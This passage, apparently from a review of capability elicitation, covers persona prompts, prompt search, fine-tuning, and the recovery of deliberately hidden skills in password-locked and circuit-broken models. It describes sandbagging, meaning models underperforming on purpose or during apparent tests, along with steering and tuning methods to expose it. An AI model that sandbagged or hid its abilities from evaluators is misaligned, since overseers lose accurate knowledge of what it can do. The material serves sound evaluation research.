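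Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended this to newer models in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took requests in which real users had assigned a role, made a second version of each without the role, and added the same constraints to both, such as a ban on commas or a fixed number of sentences. In one pair, a user asks for Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the response was a generic pipeline. With "as a data scientist" added, the response included methods for handling rare cases and a warning that the usual fluid treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury.

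Across the eight models, the role's effect on expert depth ranged from a loss of 0.2 points on a percentage scale (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to a gain of about 20 (the smallest Qwen3.5 model). GPT-5.4 gained 7.7. But every model followed the constraints less strictly in the role, by 17 to 30 points. A program checked the constraints, so the judge's taste can't explain this loss. It is unclear whether the roles made the answers more correct, because the effect was positive or negative depending on which model marked them.

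The same role gives GPT-5.4 a higher score when answers are marked for depth and a much lower one when they are marked for following instructions. A model can have a best character only for a particular task and marking rule.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Giving the model an expert role does little to improve its score on a test of facts, because the role adds no facts. A role improves performance on puzzles if it prompts the model to write out its working, and graders who value professional detail will score answers higher when a role adds it.

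The way answers are marked can also create a difference between prompts that has little to do with skill. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested 20 models on seven benchmarks. The largest gain they reported was 44 points, for Gemma 3 12B on AQuA, where it scored 23.2% with step-by-step prompting and 67.3% with an expert role. AQuA questions have five options, so 23.2% is close to guessing. But the same model solved 86% of the GSM8K problems with a plain prompt, so it could probably do some algebra.

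A likelier cause is the program that extracted the answers, which looked for the first letter or number in the right format. If a model discusses option A before settling on D, the program can record A. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, Gemma 3 12B scored 85.4% with the plain prompt, 32.8% when asked to think step by step, and 51.4% with a role. These swings seem to reflect changes in the answer's layout more than changes in knowledge of science. Hu and colleagues report a similar case, in which Llama 3.1 8B with matched experts scored 21.8% on the social science questions of MMLU, down from 77.3% and below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

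The study by Khan and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that expertise is what raises the scores. On AQuA, GPT-4o mini scored 67.3% with the plain prompt and 78.7% with its best expert role. It scored 79.5% as a politician and 76.8% as a comedian. Only the poet did badly, at 20.1%, which is again about the rate of guessing. The tables show only the best expert role and wording for each model and benchmark, so the smaller gains may be selection effects.

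How much a role helps also depends on the model's training. By default, GPT-3.5 didn't show its working on some puzzles, so a role could improve its answers by prompting it to do so. Developers have since trained models to reason at length without being asked, which removes that source of gains. Hu and colleagues still saw some of this effect in two small models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The Llama-based model's reasoning score on MT-Bench rose from 5.35 to 6.35 with the matching expert persona, but it also averaged 6.24 across all twelve personas, matched or not. They suggest that any long opening text triggers the reasoning these models learned, regardless of the persona it describes.

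### Whether the default assistant is already near the best

If expert characters rarely beat the default assistant, either the assistant is already close to the model's best or naming an expert is a poor way to find something better. In the first case, worked examples, hints and better instructions should also rarely improve on the assistant, while in the second, some of them should.

A small gain from a new prompt sometimes means that the default is close to the model's maximum, and sometimes that better prompts were not tried. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, no method improved much on the easiest arithmetic, because the model already solved over 97% of it when asked the plain question. On the date problems, the teacher role raised the score by only 2 points, while worked examples raised it by 11. In Wang and colleagues' programming experiment, hints about the approach also helped far more than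 roles. Someone who tried only roles on the date problems or the programming tasks would have wrongly concluded that the default was close to the maximum.

Telling a model "you are an expert" may add little even when there is room to improve, because it changes the character only slightly. In Lu and colleagues' map of characters, the default assistant is already close to consultants and reviewers. It is much further from bards, which may explain why prompting for a poet can lower performance a lot while prompting for a mathematician raises it only a little. A base model has no default assistant, so it could benefit more from a prompt that makes a competent speaker likely.

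An expert role could even lower the score of a model that is better at the task than most of the people whose writing it was trained on. Human mathematicians make mistakes and sometimes give up, and a model imitating one faithfully might do the same. None of these studies tests this possibility directly, and those that score answers as right or wrong test models only up to GPT-4.1. The claim that expert roles add little to accuracy is therefore an extrapolation for today's strongest models, though the loss of depth for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives no reason to expect that such roles would improve their accuracy much.

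### How fully a model takes on a role

A failed search over characters is also weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model never adopted those characters. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures adoption with two scores from 0 to 1. One measures how firmly a model speaks as the character, including when someone asks it to stop. The other measures how much the character changes the model's responses to questions about harm and values. The test characters were Voldemort, Darth Vader, Stalin and Marie Curie.

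The prompt "You are Lord Voldemort" alone changed who GPT-4.1 claimed to be, with a score of 0.85 for identity, but had much less effect on the values in its other answers, with a score of 0.18 for changed values. When the prompt also told it to speak in his voice and answer every question in character, the scores rose to 0.99 and 0.64. Three other wordings with a similar instruction gave 0.56 to 0.66 for changed values.

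Whether a prompt produces the intended character depends on the model as much as on the wording. With the fuller Voldemort prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 for identity and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35. Claude mostly answered the identity questions as its usual assistant and seldom refused them. A tester who gave both models the same expert prompt might therefore be comparing Llama playing the expert with Claude answering much as it does by default.

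These results concern identity and values, not skill. Only one scored item deals with competence. It has the character write a short Python function and then asks whether there are limits to what he knows about Python. One Voldemort replied that his knowledge was "as limitless as my thirst for power", but this claim doesn't show how well he programs. Berczi and colleagues also ran most configurations only eight times per question, and some early findings disappeared when they replaced leading questions with open ones.

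In a search, it is therefore better to write "answer every question as this expert would" than only to name the expert, and to check that the answers change in more than tone. Even this instruction may affect the model's effort rather than its skill. For this reason, *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) studies personas in programming and looks at both whether the model is willing to do the task and whether its code works. Under the conditional analysis, a model that declines to write code while playing a librarian isn't trying, so the refusal isn't evidence about the model's skill either way.

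### Room to reason, examples, tools and automatic search

The tables of Khan and colleagues make it possible to separate the effect of a role from the effect of reasoning. These are the scores of GPT-4.1, in per cent. For this model, the researchers used only the role that had worked best for GPT-4o mini, so the figures involve less selection than most of the others:

| Benchmark | Plain prompt | Step by step | Step by step, with expert role |
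|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 80.3 | 67.7 | 82.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.8 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 79.4 | 87.2 | 94.4 |
| StrategyQA (indirect questions) | 83.1 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| RACE, high school (reading) | 81.1 | 91.9 | 92.0 |
| RACE, middle school (reading) | 89.3 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 86.2 | 86.4 | 87.4 |

On five of the seven benchmarks, adding the role changed the step-by-step score by about a point or less. On the high-school reading test, for example, asking for steps added almost 11 points and the role added only 0.1 more. The main exception was OpenBookQA, where the role added another 7 points. On AQuA, most of the role's gain offset a loss from the step-by-step wording, and the final score was only 2.4 points above the plain prompt's. Since the two instructions can interact, a tester shouldn't discard one just because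 it fails alone.

Worked examples show the model what counts as an answer and which method to use. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, worked examples beat role-play prompting on six of the twelve benchmarks and did worse on the other six, so neither method can replace the other. Those results date from 2023, and the model tested needed more guidance than current ones. A model that reasons well by default may need examples mainly for unusual formats.

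Adding a tool changes more than the prompt. A model that can run code no longer has to multiply long numbers itself, so a tester who adds a code interpreter should also provide it when testing the default prompt. Otherwise the elicitation gap will include the improvement from the interpreter.

For agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the nearest equivalent of an expert role is a file of instructions that the software loads at the start. *Scientific Agents* (2026) evaluates 503 such profiles, each describing the workflow, tools and common mistakes of a scientific or engineering profession. It notes that in earlier studies of code projects, instruction files did not generally help agents complete more tasks, although one study found that agents typically finished faster and wrote less. *mimeo* (2026), which turns experts' published work into instructions for agents, cites a similar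 finding that 49 public sets of instructions made almost no difference across about 565 software tasks. Like a job title, detailed professional guidance can repeat information that a capable model already has.

Automatic prompt search requires no assumption about what will help. In a common form, a model receives the current prompt and some of the questions answered wrongly with it, then writes revisions for the next round. A revision can include a character, define an ambiguous term, specify the answer format, or warn against a frequent mistake. The danger is that it may also copy facts or answers from the sample questions into the prompt.

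Automating only the choice of character has achieved less. Khan and colleagues asked each model 100 times to name the best role for each benchmark and used its most frequent answer. On AQuA, GPT-4.1 scored 68.5% with the role it chose and 82.7% with the role from the fixed list. Xiao and colleagues found that matching roles to questions worked significantly better when a language model made the final choice than when the match relied on text similarity alone. But the better method only brought the average back to what it was with no role.

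### A search procedure

The evidence favours trying broad methods that need few resources before trying characters. The suggested procedure below is based on these results and assumes that the tester can run a fixed version of a model on a task with clear answers.

1. Before any search, write down the model version, the tools, the number of attempts per item and the marking rule. Set aside items for the final test.
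2. Run the default prompt several times. Read a sample of the answers marked wrong, to see whether the marking program misread any of them.
3. State the task and the answer format more clearly, then give the model room to reason, then add worked examples. Keep the best two prompts at each stage, because methods can interact.
4. Try a few characters on top of those prompts: an expert in the field, a narrower specialist, and someone irrelevant such as a politician. Leave out names and biographies. Include some paraphrases of the default prompt as well, to show how much the score moves with wording alone.
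5. Start an automatic search from the best prompts so far.
6. Run the default prompt and the overall winner on the items set aside.

If the politician does as well as the chemist, the gain doesn't come from chemistry, and the tester should look at what else the two prompts share.

The budget should cover the whole procedure, including prompts that fail. Suppose the tester has 1,000 items and uses 400 for the search:

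| Stage | Prompts tried | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, three runs | 1 | 1,200 |
| Format, room to reason, worked examples | 6 | 2,400 |
| Characters and paraphrases | 5 | 2,000 |
| Automatic search | 32 | 3,200 |
| Final test on 600 new items, two prompts, three runs each | none new | 3,600 |

The total is 12,400 answers, or about 25 million tokens if each answer takes 2,000. The automatic search saves compute by dropping weak prompts early. All 32 prompts answer 25 items, the best 16 answer 50 more, the best 8 another 100, and the best 4 another 200. Each round takes 800 answers, so the search takes 3,200 in all, compared with 12,000 if every prompt answered all 375 items. Du and colleagues found that weak prompts tend to stay weak while the top few change places, which supports dropping weak prompts early and testing the best ones on more items. However, the standard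 error with 25 items is about 10 points, so the first round can drop a prompt that is only slightly better than the rest.

A stopping rule prevents the tester from ending the search when the score suits them. One option is to stop when the budget runs out, or earlier if two different kinds of method in a row fail to raise the best score by at least 2 points. The rule should count kinds of method rather than prompts. Trying twenty more expert characters without improvement counts as one failed method, because it is poor evidence that worked examples would fail too. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the result is a minimum for what a longer search would find.

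The log should contain every prompt in full, with its score on each item, the sampling settings, the tokens used and the number of answers the marking program could not read. It should also record which rule ended the search and which methods the tester never tried. Another team can then rerun the winning prompt, check whether a gain came from the character or from the format, and continue the search from where it stopped with a larger budget.

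## Separating what the model could do from what the prompt or training supplied

The winning prompt from an automatic search may contain a fact or method that the model lacked. A tester who reports the resulting score as the model's own then overestimates its ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating single words from French to English. It is reasonable to test this by asking the model to imitate a professional translator, but not by pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt, because the dictionary supplies the ability being measured.

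### From a role name to the answer

Many prompts are harder to classify than the dictionary. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can work out the day of the week for any date since 1800. One test item is 9 October 1847, which was a Saturday. Given only the question, the model does little better than guessing, which is right one time in seven. The tester then tries five different additions to the prompt, and suppose that each of them raises the score to 95%:

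| What the tester adds | Example | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| A role | "You are an expert on calendars" | The model already had a way to find weekdays |
| General advice | "Work in steps and check your sums" | The same, since the advice says nothing about calendars |
| Worked examples | Six other dates with their weekdays | Probably the same, unless the examples include the working |
| A full method | A rule for finding the weekday | The model can follow a written rule and do small sums |
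| The answer | "9 October 1847 was a Saturday" | The model can copy |

The full method might be to add the day of the month, a code for the month, the last two digits of the year, a quarter of that two-digit number rounded down, and a code for the century, then divide the sum by 7. The remainder gives the weekday, counting Sunday as 0. January and February need a small correction in leap years. October's code is 0 and the code for the 1800s is 2, so the sum for 9 October 1847 is 9 + 0 + 47 + 11 + 2 = 69. The remainder is 6, which is Saturday.

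A model that can find weekdays only when the prompt contains this rule still has a useful ability, which may be all a company needs if it puts the rule into its product. But a user who asks the question without the rule will mostly get wrong answers, so an accurate claim about the model's ability must mention the rule.

Worked examples are the hardest to classify, because they can show a model which task is meant or teach it how to do the task. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?" If a model can already give all three, a single example is enough to show it which one the user wants, but that example would not teach addition to a model that couldn't add. In the calendar test, six dates with their weekdays mainly show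 the model what the task is, while six dates with every step of the calculation written out come close to giving it the rule.

### Testing what the prompt supplied

As with the instruction to output 57, the tester can detect a prompt that contains only the answer by changing the question. A model given the full rule will still pass this test, so the tester should also try dates that the rule in the prompt doesn't cover. For example, if the prompt gives the century code only for the 1800s and the model still gets dates in the 1900s right, it is using information that wasn't in the prompt.

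The tester can also plant an error in the prompt, such as changing the century code for the 1800s from 2 to 3. A model that relies on the rule will then give a weekday one day late for every date in that century. If the model still gives the right weekdays, it has another way to find them.

Another test is to give the same prompt to a weaker model that can follow written instructions but can't find weekdays unaided. If it scores 90% with the rule in the prompt, the rule accounts for most of the performance. A score of 20% is harder to interpret, because the stronger model may only be better at following the rule.

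Removing parts of the prompt shows which ones matter. Suppose a model scores 95% with a prompt that contains a role, the rule and six fully worked examples. The score might stay at 95% when either the rule or the examples are removed, but fall to 15% when both are. Each can substitute for the other, so a tester who removed only one part at a time would wrongly conclude that the model needed neither.

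The last test compares the amount of information in the prompt with the amount in the answers. One weekday out of seven carries log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, so the answers for 1,000 dates carry about 2,800 bits. The line "You are an expert on calendars" is 30 characters long, or 240 bits at 8 bits per character, so it can't contain those answers. A page of 3,000 characters could hold them all several times over. Likewise, the six weekdays given as answers in the worked examples carry about 17 bits, while twelve month codes from 0 to 6 take about 34, so the answers alone can't contain the codes.

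Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this comparison into a general measure. They treat everything that someone adds to a model as one computer program, whether it is a prompt, a set of training examples or a change to the weights. The complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model's weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with access to the weights:

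C(T at δ | θ) = min length(program), over programs that score at least δ

Nobody can compute the minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for short programs that work. The length of any such program is an upper limit on the minimum. They use the model to compress prompts and examples, so text that the model predicts well takes few bits to encode.

On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the three pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with nothing added. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. A control that resembles the weaker-model test replaced the weights of the smaller Olmo3 7B with random numbers. The best score found with a program fell from 67.6% to 1.1%, so almost all of the 67.6% depended on what pre-training had put into the weights. But a model with random weights can't read, so the control doesn't separate skill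 at mathematics from the ability to follow examples.

A short program also doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. The weekday rule and its codes take about 500 characters, or 4,000 bits before compression, so they would fit into 4,358 bits. A program that small can't hold a long list of answers or a large body of facts, but it can hold a short method that is new to the model. The tester needs the other tests to detect that.

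### What fine-tuning shows about the original model

Fine-tuning raises the same problem, because the training examples may teach the model a skill or bring out one it already had. Harding and Sharadin count the tuned model as a different model because they see no difference in kind between tuning a model and training a new one from the old one's weights. They still accept tuning that takes little computation as indirect evidence about the original model, so they suggest it could be a practical alternative to searching through prompts. The amount of computation could then measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

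Training can bring out a capability by changing very few of a model's weights. In experiments reported in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. These models have billions of weights, so most of what they needed for the tasks must have been in the weights that didn't change.

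A large change to a model reveals little about the original model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that the pre-trained SmolLM3 3B's score on GSM8K stopped rising only when the program used to adapt it reached about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model, so a program of that length could replace it.

Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model learns during tuning rather than how much someone adds to it. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprising it finds the correct answer. This surprise, ℓ, is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to that answer. After training, they measure the average surprise on new examples, L. The excess description length (EDL) for n training examples is

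EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

In the calendar task, a model that guesses has a surprise of 2.8 bits per date. Suppose one model already has a method and needs the examples only to identify the task. Its surprise might be 2.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 bits on four examples, and 0.1 bits on new dates, so its EDL is 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2 bits. Suppose another model has to learn the method, and its surprise falls steadily from 2.8 to 0.1 bits over 200 examples. Its average surprise is 1.45 bits, so its EDL is 200 × (1.45 − 0.1) = 270 bits. Both models end up equally accurate, but the second learned about 84 times as much from its training.

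Donoway and colleagues expect the information gained per example to fall from the start when tuning elicits a skill. When tuning teaches one, they expect that it may rise at first, because the model has to learn several pieces before it can use any of them on new items. In an experiment that supports this distinction, they first taught models a skill such as multiplication, and a later task that had needed teaching then needed only elicitation. This cut the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

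Donoway and colleagues also suggest shuffling the training answers at random as a control. The EDL should then be close to zero, since nothing in the examples helps with new items. They recommend scoring only the answer itself, because a model's first few examples may mostly teach it how to lay out its answer.

### Why cost is an imperfect measure of depth

The amount of tuning needed to bring out an ability is some evidence of how deeply it is buried, but that amount also depends on the training method. Donoway and colleagues stress that the same examples can give different EDLs under different training procedures. A tester who chooses a poor learning rate could make an ability look more deeply buried than it is.

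Success after a little tuning is stronger evidence that a model already had a skill if the skill would take many examples to teach from scratch. The weekday rule is short, so a model could learn it from a few examples even if its weights contained nothing about calendars. A large vocabulary would take many more. Tuning a weaker model on the same examples with the same procedure helps to show whether the tuning taught the skill or drew out an existing one.

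Earlier training can also change the program length needed to reach a given score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that pre-trained Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. They interpret this as post-training making existing abilities easier to reach. But the post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems, as they acknowledge, so some of the drop may come from teaching the model new abilities.

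Sometimes the same round of tuning both elicits knowledge a model already had and teaches it something new. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned language models to match medical terms with their identifiers in a standard catalogue, the Human Phenotype Ontology. How quickly a model acquired a fact depended strongly on whether its weights already contained part of it. The study suggests that tuning may strengthen some weak associations and create other associations from scratch, though it did not examine this directly. One model couldVpartly know a fact that another did not know at all. There may therefore be no single answer to whether tuning elicited or taught the catalogue as a whole.

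### Models with a known hidden skill

It would be easier to judge these methods on a model known to have a skill it doesn't show. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models in 2024 by training each one to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. One model with 7 billion parameters wrote good code with the password, but without it wrote code like that of Pythia-1B, a model about a seventh of its size. An earlier forum post, *Password-locked models*, listed testing evaluations on models that "aren't trying" as one purpose of the design.

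The default character of a password-locked model is, in effect, a weak programmer. This case is like that of the student who never carries, except that the researchers can measure what the weights can do by using the password. They then try to recover the same performance without the password.

Fine-tuning on good answers usually worked with very few examples. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full solution is more informative than a single-letter answer and harder to memorise. A choice among four letters carries at most 2 bits, so a model needs more examples to identify the behaviour the tester wants.

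Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training on one kind of task could unlock another, even when the two had different passwords. This is good evidence that tuning elicited skills the model already had, because examples from one area can't have taught the content of the rest. On the multiple-choice questions, how well the training generalized depended on the subject.

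Recovery was weaker in several situations:

- **Poor examples.** When the examples came from the weaker model Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often fell well short of what they could do with the password. Adding more examples didn't close the gap.
- **Examples from outside the lock.** Training on a kind of problem that the lock had not covered was not very effective.
- **No examples, only marks.** In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce some good answers before training can reward them. This recovered most of the hidden skill at programming. It did worse on mathematics, where the imitated Pythia-1B was so weak that the locked model rarely found a correct solution. A model locked to produce random tokens didn't recover at all.

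Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues' results make such a test less conclusive, because a model tuned on poor examples may not reach its full ability. This problem is likely to be worst when a model is better than anyone who could write the examples.

These models also show that the effort needed to recover a hidden skill depends on what the tester already has. The password is only a few tokens long, so by Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure the skill is very easy to access. But their measure leaves out the effort of finding the program, and a search over prompts might never find the password. A short round of training on one good solution can also unlock the skill. A tester who has no good solutions and relies on reinforcement learning may find the skill hard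 to recover, or miss it entirely.

### Comparing ways to recover a hidden skill

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to recover hidden skills from models like these: prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. It also included circuit-broken models, whose training diverts their activations so that they stop producing coherent answers. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could recover the skills in that study but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks, so Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

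Le and colleagues argue that steering failed because of how it changed the activations. The usual method adds a fixed amount in some direction. Theirs sets the activations' position along that direction to a chosen value. If h is the list of activations at one layer, v is a direction of length 1 and t is the chosen value, the new activations are

h − (h · v)v + tv

The vector v is the model's average activation when it answers well minus its average activation when it underperforms. The value t is the average position of the model's activations along v when it answers well.

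In one locked model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, the position was −28 without the password and +68 with it. Accuracy on new questions stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way, to around +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to 0, which is 29% of the way, recovered only 26% of the gap. Steering can therefore appear to fail when the push is too small to reach the threshold, even though a larger push would work.

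Their method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, matching fine-tuning. In three of Hofstätter and colleagues' own locked models, it recovered 94%, 99% and only 44%. The change the method makes can't have supplied the answers, because it writes the same values for every question. The same kind of change in a random direction recovered none of the gap.

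However, the method starts from activations recorded while the model performs well. In their main experiments, Le and colleagues obtained these by using the password, which Greenblatt and colleagues had ruled out for themselves. Two to five pairs of good and bad runs are enough to find the direction, but a tester who has never seen the model succeed may have none. So the result shows that the lock is simple and easy to remove for someone who can find it, but is weaker evidence that the method would discover a skill nobody suspected.

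The case for fine-tuning has also become less clear. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tested several methods on locked and circuit-broken versions of Mistral. "Sandbagged" means that a model performs below its ability, as these models' training makes them do. The method it proposes alters attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

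| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Altering attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

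On the locked models, putting five examples in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning, but on the circuit-broken base model it worked much worse. Fine-tuning was also inconsistent. Tuning all the weights of the locked base model gave an average accuracy of 28.2% over five trials, with results varying by about 17 points around that average, so some of fine-tuning's poor results may reflect unstable training rather than a limit of the approach.

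A tester who used only one of the older methods would have badly underestimated at least one of these models, which is a reason to try prompts, tuning and, where possible, changes to the activations before concluding that a skill is absent. Circuit-breaking also remains difficult for Le and colleagues' method, because the model diverts its activations again at every step and undoes the fixed change.

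### How a trained-in lock differs from a natural gap

In all these experiments, researchers hid a skill on purpose, and methods that recover it may not recover skills hidden for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons for caution. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule, answering well if the password is present and badly if not, while a naturally hidden skill may depend on the context in more complicated ways. They had also trained most of their models to do the task well before locking them, which may have made the skill unusually easy to recover. Finally, their weak characters attempted the task, which gave reinforcement learning something to reward, but a model outside these experiments might never attempt it.

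They tested one of these concerns with small models that learned to apply chains of simple functions to numbers. Some models learned the skill first and then the lock, while others learned both together. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. That was still a small number, but these models had only 18 million parameters.

Le and colleagues' results suggest that the cause of the weakness also matters. They studied models that underperformed because of an instruction in the prompt, because of a fine-tuned lock, or because reinforcement learning had rewarded wrong answers during apparent tests. A direction that undid a lock on one set of questions also worked on others, and one found with school science questions brought out hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects. But each of the three causes had its own direction. The directions for prompted and fine-tuned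 weakness were nearly at right angles, and neither worked on the other kind of weakness. A method that performs perfectly on password-locked models may therefore do nothing for a model that is weak because of the role it is playing.

Natural cases are harder to study because few are known and nobody has a password that reveals the model's true skill. Greenblatt and colleagues mention an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated. Changing the user's description brings out the better answers. When no such comparison exists and tuning doesn't help, the tester has good evidence against a simple lock. The model may still have a skill that the tuning examples were too poor to elicit, or it may have only part of the knowledge the task requires.

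## Choosing the figure for a safety assessment

A company usually has to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows exactly which skills its weights contain. If it wants to rule out a harmful ability, such as breaking into computer systems, a figure that is too low is dangerous because someone outside may find a prompt that the testers missed. A figure that is too high is dangerous if the company wants to rely on the model for protective work, such as checking code for security flaws, because people will stop doing the checks themselves.

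To rule out an ability, a safety assessment should use the highest performance that testers can elicit, plus a margin for what they missed. Their search should be at least as thorough as that of the people who might misuse the model. If the assessment relies on the model having an ability, it should use the model's default performance, or its worst performance across the prompts that users will actually write, minus a margin.

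### One model and two decisions

Suppose a company has a new model and two sets of 200 test items. Each item in the first set asks the model to exploit a flaw in a program. Each item in the second gives it code with a planted flaw to find. The company will add strong safeguards before release unless it can show that the model solves fewer than 50% of the attack tasks. It will let the model replace a human code reviewer if the model catches at least 90% of the planted flaws. The testers chose their best prompts on other items and got these results:

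| Condition | Attack tasks solved | Planted flaws caught |
|---|---|---|
| Worst ordinary wording | 3% | 78% |
| Default prompt | 12% | 92% |
| Best prompt found | 31% | 97% |
| Best prompt, version without refusals | 40% | not tested |
| The same version, fine-tuned on attack tasks | 46% | not tested |

The default assistant solves 12% of the attack tasks, mostly because it refuses 70% of them. It solves 40% of the tasks it attempts (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12). A version of the model that the developer never trained to refuse, or has trained to stop refusing, attempts every task. It solves 40% of them, so its score is a better measure of the model's skill.

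The company can't rule the ability out, even though the highest score, 46%, is below the limit of 50%. With 200 tasks, the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 200), or 3.5 points, so the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is 46 + 1.645 × 3.5, or about 52%. This bound accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks. If the company had retested its previous model a year after release, using newer tools, and the best score had risen by 8 points, allowing for a similar rise would bring the figure to about 60%. The company should add the safeguards, even though a user who simply asks the default assistant for an attack will usually get nothing.

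For code review, the margin of error is subtracted from the score instead of added. The default prompt's 92% is above the required 90%, but its lower limit is about 89%. Reviewers who write their own requests could get much worse results, since the model caught only 78% of the flaws with one ordinary wording. The best prompt scored 97%, with a lower limit of 95%. The company can use that figure if it builds the prompt into its reviewing tool and prevents users from changing it, because that prompt is then the tool's default.

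Even 95% may overstate how well the model performs when someone is trying to get bad code past it. If the model catches nearly every flaw of one kind but 60% of another, an attacker will learn to plant the second kind. A tester who expects attackers should score the model separately on each kind of flaw, using enough examples of each to get a reliable score, and report the lowest.

### Whose effort the testers should match

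Several developers of the most capable models publish policies that tie dangerous abilities to safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original version of Anthropic's policy, in which the company defined levels of capability, set the protections each level required, and committed to pause if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Because companies change these documents often, a statement about what one requires needs a date.

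Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, defines its weapons thresholds partly by who is using the model. A model reaches the threshold for existing chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It reaches the threshold for new weapons if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from top programmes.

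These descriptions help to fix both the set P and the budget in the elicited maximum, E(P). A science graduate might try ordinary prompts and tricks shared online. A well-funded team could also build tools around the model or, if it stole the weights, retrain them. The same model could have a low maximum for the graduate and a high one for the team.

A threshold can include a cost limit. Anthropic counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. A model that could do the work only at a hundred times the cost of the staff would not meet this condition, however well it could score with unlimited computing. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was the probable cause.

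OpenAI and the European Union have tied testing more directly to the attacker's effort. In its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI aimed to approximate the full capability that the adversary in each threat scenario could extract. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI law, asks them to match the relevant misusers' ability to elicit capabilities from the model, and to test it with tools and surrounding software like those it will have in use. Google DeepMind was less specific about attackers in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025). It sought to equip models with suitable software and other additions so that its tests would reflect the systems people were likely to build with them.

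This reasoning does not apply to harm that a model causes on its own initiative, since no outsider is searching for a prompt. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic expects a developer's case for AI systems with access to sensitive assets to combine several kinds of evidence, probably including evidence that the models cannot commit irreversible sabotage and that they lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. Showing that a model lacks the ability requires the maximum figure, while showing that it lacks the propensity requires evidence about what it does across the range of situations it will meet at work, including any characters it drifts into there.

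### Testing versions without refusals

Refusal training mostly affects whether a model attempts a task, so the released assistant can score low on a skill the model still has. In its 2024 guidelines on elicitation, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, similarly distinguished real failures from spurious ones. Spurious failures, such as refusals or badly formatted tool requests, could be removed with a modest amount of further work.

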